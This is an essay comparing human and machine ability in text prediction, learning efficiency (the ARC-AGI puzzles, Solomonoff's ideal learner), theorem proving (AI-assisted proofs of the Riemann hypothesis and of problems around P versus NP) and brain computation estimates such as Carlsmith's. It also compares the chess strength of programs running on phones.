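Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022). They asked 60 people to guess the next token in passages of web text. The participants made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. On the same text, GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 49% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters did better than every participant except one, who guessed only 70 tokens.

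Guessing the most likely token is only part of prediction, so a second experiment estimated people's loss. Participants saw two candidates for the next token, one from the real text and one suggested by a language model, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Their estimated loss was again worse than that of relatively small models.

The participants had little practice at guessing tokens, an unfamiliar unit that may be only part of a word. Practice within the experiment doesn't seem to have helped much, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses were right between 26% and 36% of the time. Months of training might raise those scores. A model with 125 million parameters needs only about 250 million elementary calculations per token, which an ordinary phone can do in a fraction of a second, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't explain why people do worse. They have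 read much less than the model, and they normally read for meaning, with no reason to attach exact probabilities to the next word.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that progress in predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. The table uses the loss figures in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the actual next token.

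| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss compound over a passage, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over 100 tokens, a predictor with a loss of 0.76 assigns the real text about ten billion times the probability that a predictor with a loss of 0.99 does.

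In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

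The faster fall may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly catching up. The data cover only 13 models from one company, which is too few to tell. However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has now published a curve for Anthropic's models, and their loss has also been falling.

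Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises two problems with the measurements. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, possibly without adjusting the figures. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model with a loss of 1.25 on five-character tokens predicts text as well per character as one with a loss of 1.0 on four-character tokens.

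Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. The improvement came almost entirely from later training, which teaches a model to reason and carry out tasks. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

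### Why the lowest possible loss is unknown

No person has taken OpenAI's test, but on web text people are worse than small models, and the loss of large models is still falling. People must therefore be well short of the best possible prediction. Nobody knows how far, because loss combines avoidable error with irreducible uncertainty, as the Brier score does:

loss = uncertainty of the text itself + avoidable error

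At a bus stop where three of every four buses are number 10s, a passenger who gives the next bus a 75% chance of being a 10 has an average surprise of 0.81 bits. A passenger who says 50% has an average surprise of 1 bit, of which 0.19 is avoidable. Calculating the avoidable part requires the true frequencies, which can't be counted for real text because most long passages have appeared only once. A good predictor's average surprise puts an upper limit on the uncertainty of the text, but nothing rules out a better predictor.

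Researchers can try to extrapolate. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ *N*<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 ÷ *D*<sup>0.28</sup>

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. As both grow without limit, the loss falls towards 1.69. But when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they had reconstructed from one of the original charts, the limit came out at 1.82. For a model the size of Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the first fit implies an avoidable loss of about 0.25 and the second about 0.16. Both limits also apply only to models of the same general design with the same kind of training text, and a better method might go lower.

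The lowest possible loss also depends on how much computation the predictor can use. Suppose a document contains a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors. The ideal observer would calculate the factors and predict their digits with certainty. A predictor with a realistic amount of computation would have to guess most of them. Passwords and the results of coin tosses may remain unpredictable however much computation is available.

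### How many words a child hears

In 2023 Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on about as much language as a child receives. They estimated that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by age 13.

The companies with the strongest models seldom publish how much text they train on, but Alibaba reported in 2025 that it trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of three English words to four tokens, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the roughly 100 million words a 13-year-old has heard.

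This ratio exaggerates the difference in sample efficiency, meaning how well something is learned for a given amount of data or practice, because Qwen3 also covers more than 100 languages and a good deal of law, chemistry and programming. Models need much less text when the aim is narrower. The best entries in the first BabyLM contest learned from 100 million words or fewer and outscored some models trained on trillions of words on the contest's tests of grammar and simple language understanding.

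Some words are also more useful to learn from than others. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text reduced the computation needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 12, while better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. A parent who names the object a child is looking at may provide better data than any collection of web pages.

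Children also learn from more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes pass through a child's optic nerves in the first four years, roughly as much data as the text used to train the largest language models. But children born blind learn to talk at close to the usual age, so visual data can't be essential for learning language. Even with a generous allowance for what they learn from besides words, children seem to learn language from far less data than large models do.

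### Chollet's definition of intelligence

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can give a program as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or training data. The chess program AlphaZero played about 44 million training games against itself, while a person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing the game, but we can't infer the same about a program.

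Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)]

Here "priors" means what the system knew about the task beforehand, and "experience" means what it took in while learning. The difficulty of generalising is high when the final test differs greatly from the practice. If two students start with equal knowledge of chess and reach the same standard, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first is much more intelligent by this definition. Chollet has also claimed that intelligence has an upper limit and that people are not far below it.

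Chollet created a set of puzzles, now known as ARC-AGI, to measure this efficiency. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers is little help. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, the puzzles assume only "core knowledge", which people have at birth or acquire very early with little teaching. Chollet's examples include simple counting, basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

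### Results on ARC-AGI

People find most of the puzzles easy but do not solve them all. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles of the first version. About ten people tried each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases. For the harder second version, ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

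Machines have now largely solved ARC-AGI-2 as well. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the hidden puzzles in the 2026 competition, whose results came out on 4 December. The best score a year earlier was 24.03%.

Some much smaller systems do fairly well after very little training. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples from the puzzles it would be tested on. Training took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The network solved 44% of the public puzzles on which the online workers averaged 64%, but it solved only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The workers had seen hardly any such puzzles, but they had decades of experience with shapes and objects.

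The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games with no instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, so the number of actions they take is a direct measure of experience. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, gives the score for each completed level as

level score = (actions by a typical human ÷ actions by the AI)²

with a maximum of 115%. If the human figure is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The human figure comes from near the middle of the people tested. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that each person had a single attempt at a game they had never seen, with the same information an AI receives.

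*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI score rose from 0.51% in March 2026 to 7.78% in July. By September it was close to 100%. The table shows later results under two set-ups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning.

| Model | Keeps only its notes | Also keeps its reasoning |
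|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

The second set-up seems fairer, because people don't forget their train of thought after every move. It also helped earlier models. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6's scores tripled when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

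ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. People therefore take more actions than they need to, even in games that the organisers chose because people could solve them. The scores don't show how many more, because an AI reaches the maximum score for a level once it uses 7% fewer actions than the human figure. The human figure is also not an upper limit on human performance. Chollet has said that about ten people tried each game and between two and eight finished it.

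GPT-6 Astra learned these games from less experience than people did, but that doesn't make it more intelligent by Chollet's definition. Its training on a vast amount of text, and probably on many games and puzzles, counts as prior knowledge, and nobody has measured how much of that knowledge was relevant. Its best run also cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, so it used a lot of computation for each action it saved.

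### The best possible learner

Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner in 1964. To predict the next symbol in a sequence, it considers every computer program that would print the sequence so far and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>. Short programs count for much more than long ones, which is a precise form of the idea that simpler explanations are more likely. The probability of each possible next symbol is the share of the total weight held by the programs that print it next.

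The sequence 01010101 could come from a program that repeats 01 forever, or from one that prints 01 four times and then only 1s. If the first program is 10 bits long and the second is 15, the first has 32 times the weight. If these were the only two programs, the chance that the next symbol is 0 would be 32 in 33, or 97%.

The method comes with a strong guarantee. Suppose the sequence really comes from a source that a program of *K* bits could describe. That program is among those the method considers, with a weight of 2<sup>−*K*</sup>. The method must therefore give any text at least 2<sup>−*K*</sup> times the probability that the true source gives it, and taking logarithms shows that

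total surprise of Solomonoff's method ≤ total surprise of a predictor that knew the source from the start + *K* bits

The extra surprise is a fixed total, so its average per word shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. If a one-megabyte program (8 million bits) could describe the source of the 100 million words a child hears, having to learn would cost the method at most 0.08 bits a word. But if the description took a gigabyte, the limit would be 80 bits a word, which is too high to be useful. The theory guarantees success in the long run, but it may be of little use when data is limited.

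No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. The method requires identifying which programs eventually print the sequence, but some programs run for ever without printing it, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all the programs that never stop. A computer can get closer to the right probabilities by running more and more programs, but it can never calculate how close it is.

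AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by the mathematician Marcus Hutter in 2000, extends Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. It considers every program that could be producing what it has observed, gives shorter ones more weight, as before, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that none can carry out Solomonoff's method.

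AIXI's guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff's because an agent can do permanent damage while it is learning. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI's behavior depends heavily on the programming language used to measure program length. They constructed languages in which AIXI initially assigns a probability close to 1 to losing all future rewards if it departs from a particular routine, so it follows the routine forever and never discovers that this is false. Changing the language alters *K* by at most the length of a program that translates between the two, which hardly matters when predicting a billion symbols but could greatly affect the result of a 30-move game. A learner can therefore be the best possible only relative to a prior.

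### What evolution supplied

People start with built-in assumptions about the world. Chollet rejects both the idea that the mind begins as a blank slate, like a neural network with random settings, and the idea that it is just a collection of special-purpose programs. If babies are born expecting objects to persist and other people to have goals, some of what looks like fast learning is knowledge they already had.

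Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They took a simple game with ladders, enemies and a key, and changed its appearance but not its rules. In some versions, players could no longer tell by looking what an object was for, or even which patches were objects. People solved the original in about two minutes, but took more than 20 when they couldn't use some kinds of prior knowledge. Some of that knowledge is learned, such as what a ladder looks like, but the results show how much human sample efficiency depends on games resembling the world.

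It is also unclear how to count what evolution contributed. The human genome has about three billion letters of two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, and only a fraction of that concerns the brain. Measured this way, a child's inherited knowledge is tiny compared with the text used to train a language model. But natural selection shaped the genome over hundreds of millions of years, through the successes and failures of an enormous number of animals. If all those lives count as training data, children may not learn more efficiently than the models.

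Researchers can avoid part of this problem by using a task so small that they can easily work out how the best possible learner would do. In 1994 Robert Nosofsky and colleagues repeated an experiment that Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. People saw eight figures that differed in three features, such as shape and size, and learned by trial and error which four belonged to each of two groups. A learner with a perfect memory would need to see each figure at most once. When a single feature decided the group, people were nearly perfect by the third or fourth showing of each figure. In the hardest version, the group depended on whether a figure had an odd or even number of certain features, and people were still wrong about one time in ten after seeing every figure about 20 times.

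## Proving theorems

Nobody can work out what a perfect mathematician would have proved by now, although researchers could work out how quickly a perfect learner would sort eight figures into two groups. Theorems follow from axioms that anyone can read, so an ideal observer with unlimited computation would know every provable theorem at once. People fall short of that because finding proofs takes thought, not because they lack information. We can see how far short only when someone goes further than the profession had, as AI systems did several times in 2026.

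### The Riemann hypothesis

A smooth formula closely approximates the number of primes below *x*. Below one trillion there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the formula is off by about 38,000. If the Riemann hypothesis of 1859 is true, the error can never be much larger than the square root of *x*, and at one trillion it can be at most about 1.1 million. The errors are determined by the zeros of the zeta function, and Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line.

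On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted Lean's statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof.

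*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two very different ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and he found the corresponding situation for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline of the advances that led to the proof begins on 6 October with a related result from OpenAI and ends on 16 November. He has not disclosed how much computation the work took (Grey Enlightenment, *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, 2026).

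Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version passed six checkers in five hours. The first machine proof was therefore also far from the best possible one, since it was more than 220 times as long as it needed to be. People still have no complete version they can read. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with three AI systems, rests on 13 statements that it does not fully prove.

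Better figures are available for the computation used in an earlier attempt. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related question, the share of zeros that can be proved to lie on the critical line. Brian Conrey proved in 1989 that at least 40% do, and three decades of further work raised the figure to 41.6%. According to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, Claude raised it to 67.2% after 650 unsuccessful ideas and 31 million tokens of output.

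### Navier–Stokes and FrontierMath

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that it can when a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing about 130 billion tokens, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computation cost several million dollars.

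OpenAI's staff chose the problem and gave different versions of it to separate groups of agents. When about 100 agents solved a similar problem for fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from other problems, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups.

The agents also built on a human method, described in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa stack infinitely many well-behaved flows so that the combination reaches infinite speed. Their version needed an irregular outside force, and the agents found a way to make the force smooth. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on related problems with Alpöge, and he has asked whether OpenAI's model benefited from drafts the two had put into OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies having seen their work but cannot rule out that anonymised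 usage data improved its models.

The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath Tier 4, an exam of research-level math problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. When the exam appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Specialists wrote the problems and knew the answers, so even a perfect score can't show that a machine has surpassed mathematicians as a group. But the result does show that it's possible to do better than any individual, since probably no single mathematician knows enough fields to solve nearly all of the problems.

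### Output and reasoning

Mathematicians missed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so they could have proved more than they did. But this doesn't show that they reasoned badly given the computation they had.

The proof was not within reach for the full 167 years. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, so a central idea was missing for most of that time. The proof also draws on far more mathematics than Alpöge had expected. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. A model that has read most of the published literature is well placed to find such connections, and this advantage comes from memory as much as from reasoning.

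The amount of work matters too. Someone talking at 150 words a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 5,400 years to produce as much text as the agents wrote on Navier–Stokes. Sixty specialists working on the problem full time for the past 90 years would have put in the same number of working years. The comparison shows that the agents used a lot of thought to win, though it doesn't measure computation, because people don't think only in words.

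People may also have been close to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. He says it is far from ready and has many problems. If he can repair it, the machine's lead over mathematicians on this problem will be a few months or years.

Other results are harder to explain by effort alone. At the same talking speed, the 31 million tokens behind the August result equal about 15 months of work for one person. That result improved the figure by 25 percentage points, while specialists had gained less than two in 30 years. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another case, a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on it. Three researchers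 solved it in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, and say the main ideas came entirely from AI.

These cases suggest that mathematicians overlook some results that don't require a huge search. The cases don't show how efficiently people reason, because a token from a large model may take far more computation than a spoken word, and training the model took much more. AI companies also choose which results to publish. For example, OpenAI tried its agents on all the open Millennium problems and announced the one they solved.

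### Checking a proof and finding one

Each line of a formal proof must follow from earlier lines by fixed rules, so the time to check a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length. Translating a known proof into this form is also becoming routine. People took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, translated the proof into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

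Finding a proof is harder because the possibilities multiply. If there are *b* plausible next steps at each point, there are *b*<sup>*n*</sup> possible proofs of *n* steps. Someone who can examine *A* of them can therefore search all proofs up to a length of

*n* = log *A* ÷ log *b*

| Plausible next steps at each point | Steps reached with a trillion attempts | Steps reached with 1,000 trillion attempts |
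|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 |
| 1.1 on average | 290 | 362 |

With a thousand times as much computation, a search can find proofs only a quarter longer, while better judgement about which steps to try can make them several times longer. A mathematician's skill is largely this judgement, and a machine can exceed people by judging better as well as by searching faster. The best possible performance therefore depends on how far judgement can replace search.

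Thinking can't completely replace search. A program that tries every possible text in order of length will eventually reach a proof of any provable statement. If the statement has no proof, the program will run forever, and Turing's result on the halting problem means there is no general way to tell in advance which will happen.

This leaves open the more practical problem of finding a proof of limited length. In 1956 the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how fast a machine could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. Gödel wrote that if the time grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*², a machine could take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions.

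### P versus NP in December 2026

Gödel's question is now part of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of their size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group in a moment by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems, including the search for short proofs, are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have fast methods or none does.

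P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect to see a proof "by man or machine", because it would have to rule out every efficient algorithm and nobody has a good approach. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries of mathematics in months, and that people eventually proved the best way to stack spheres even though they had to rule out every better arrangement. Traders on a prediction market put the chance of an answer before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction but thinks 5% was too low.

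The proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is one reason for the optimism. Suppose a table shows which of *n* workers can do which of *n* jobs. A quantity called the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a suitable job. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that no formula built from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps limited by a fixed power of *n*. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) gives Anthropic's minimum as

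2<sup>*c* × (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup>

where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, a table of 1,024 workers would need at least three million steps. The best known method needs about 2<sup>1,024</sup>, so the proof leaves most of the gap open. It also covers only one kind of calculation, while a proof of P ≠ NP would have to cover every kind.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, has already been refuted. It concerns satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of values for *n* yes-or-no variables meets a list of conditions. Trying every choice takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> attempts. When each condition involves three variables, better methods had reduced this to about 1.31<sup>*n*</sup>. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that the base, here 1.31, can't be brought arbitrarily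 close to 1. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation, an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any such exponential.

The algorithms are useless in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of OpenAI's two versions tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables or conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Anthropic's algorithm is faster than trying every possibility only with more than 10<sup>10,000</sup> variables, according to Voss (2026) in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*. The refutation also falls well short of proving P = NP. A method that took 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would refute the hypothesis, but with 10,000 variables it would still need about 10<sup>30</sup> steps. Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to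 95% after the refutation, and raised it to 96% after the proofs about the permanent.

### Which limits on AI would change

If someone found a fast, practical algorithm showing that P = NP, a computer could find the best answer to almost any problem whose answers it can check quickly. It could find any proof of reasonable length, possibly including proofs that settle the remaining Millennium Prize problems. It could also break most encryption, which relies on keys being easy to check and hard to find. Machines could learn better too, because they could find the shortest fast program that reproduces some data. That would bring them much closer to Solomonoff's ideal learner, which relies mainly on short programs.

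Even if P equals NP, the algorithm might be too slow to use, and little would change. A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no fast method works for every such problem, but it wouldn't rule out proving any particular theorem. The limit applies to brains as much as to computers, so it gives no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that, apart from breaking codes, few practical problems still seem to need P = NP, because existing methods already handle most of them.

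The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis has removed one theoretical limit on AI. Standard language models compare every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. In 2022 Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this growth if a stronger version of the hypothesis holds. That version is now known to be false too, so their proof no longer rules out a faster method, though nobody has found one that gives the same results.

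Perfect play at chess on arbitrarily large boards would remain hard even if P = NP, because mathematicians have proved that the time needed to find the best move grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever the method. The same is true of Go under Japanese rules. These proofs don't cover boards of a fixed size, so they don't rule out a shortcut for the ordinary 64-square chessboard.

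## What could be done with a brain's worth of computation

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem used millions of dollars' worth of computation, so we can learn little from their success about how well mathematicians use their brains. A fairer test compares people with machines that have no more computation than a brain, but published estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of thousands.

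### Estimates of the brain's computation

The best-known estimate comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and measured computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

The method he trusts most counts the signals that pass between brain cells. A brain has between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the junctions where one cell affects another. On average, a signal crosses each of them between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second in total. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, then

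computation needed = (10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals a second) × (1 to 100 operations) = 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software. He also scaled up from parts of the brain whose work machines can already imitate, such as the visual cortex, but gives those estimates less weight.

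Physics sets a much higher limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Carlsmith estimates a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

He lists many reasons for caution. His training is in philosophy, the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The estimate also leaves out memory and data movement, which often limit real computers more than arithmetic does. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* doubts that floating-point operations can sensibly measure a nervous system at all.

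That doubt matters less here than it might seem, because Carlsmith estimates how large a computer would be enough to do what a brain does, whatever happens inside the brain. He points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so a better program might match people with far less computation than his estimate.

### Twenty watts

A comparison can also hold energy fixed. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* puts the brain's power use at about 20 watts, while *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* uses a figure of 12 watts.

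Limiting a machine to the brain's power is much stricter than limiting it to Carlsmith's central figure for the brain's computation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second but draws 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. At 20 watts, a machine with the same efficiency would perform about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second.

Only a small part of the brain's energy seems to go to computation. *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, the preprint of a 2021 paper by William Levy and Victoria Calvert, estimates that computation in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses 0.1 watts. It estimates that long-distance communication between cortical cells uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much.

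Comparing that 0.1 watts with a computer's total power use would be a mistake, because computers also spend most of their energy moving data. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that a chip uses 20 femtojoules to add two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much to fetch them from memory. The 0.1-watt figure also depends on which of a cell's activities one counts as computing. Levy and Calvert calculate that a neuron's computation falls short of the physical ideal by a factor of 10<sup>8</sup>, but engineers can't get close to that ideal either, so the factor is a poor guide to what a better design could achieve on 20 watts.

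### Ten bits a second

Human behaviour looks very slow beside these figures. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated how much information people's actions carry. For an expert typist copying English text, they calculate

2 words a second × 5 characters a word × 1 bit a character = 10 bits a second

Typists rely on the predictability of English and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in otherwise very different activities.

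| Activity | Bits a second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 5 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 12 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 18 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The rates vary tenfold, but the gap between behaviour and the senses is much larger. The six million cone cells in one eye can each transmit about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total.

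The main objection is that the figure leaves out the control of movement. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk, though he accepted the figure for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, makes a related point about the Rubik's cube. A solver chooses a few turns a second. Each turn takes precise control of grip, joints and muscles, but only the choice of turn counts towards the 10 bits.

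Zheng and Meister reply to one argument about unconscious processing. Kittens that grow up seeing only vertical stripes develop a different visual cortex, but Zheng and Meister calculate that this change reflects only about two bits of information about the world. Their reply concerns learning, so it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about the control of movement.

Even if the figure of 10 bits a second is right, it hardly limits how good a person's answers can be. A chess player who takes three minutes to choose among 35 legal moves produces about five bits, or 0.03 bits a second, and a perfect player taking the same time would produce no more. The rate of intake may matter more. Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second without sleeping for 100 years would take in less than four gigabytes.

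### Chess on a phone

In August 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4 won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Its performance rating was 2898, higher than any person's rating at the time, although ten games give only a rough figure. It ran on an HTC Touch HD, a phone with a 528-megahertz processor, and examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second.

The table compares that phone and a current one with a brain. The phone figures are approximate, and many of a phone's operations are simpler than the ones Carlsmith counts.

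| | Operations a second | Share of Carlsmith's central figure | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10<sup>13</sup>–10<sup>17</sup> | – | 12–20 watts |
| Current phone | 10<sup>11</sup>–10<sup>12</sup> | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | About 5 watts |
| Phone from 2009 | 5 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 1 in 2,000,000 | About 1 watt |

A current phone can run Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, at about a million positions a second. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives Stockfish's April 2026 rating as 3652. That rating comes from games between programs on desktop computers, so it isn't directly comparable with human ratings, but Stockfish on a phone would still beat the world champion.

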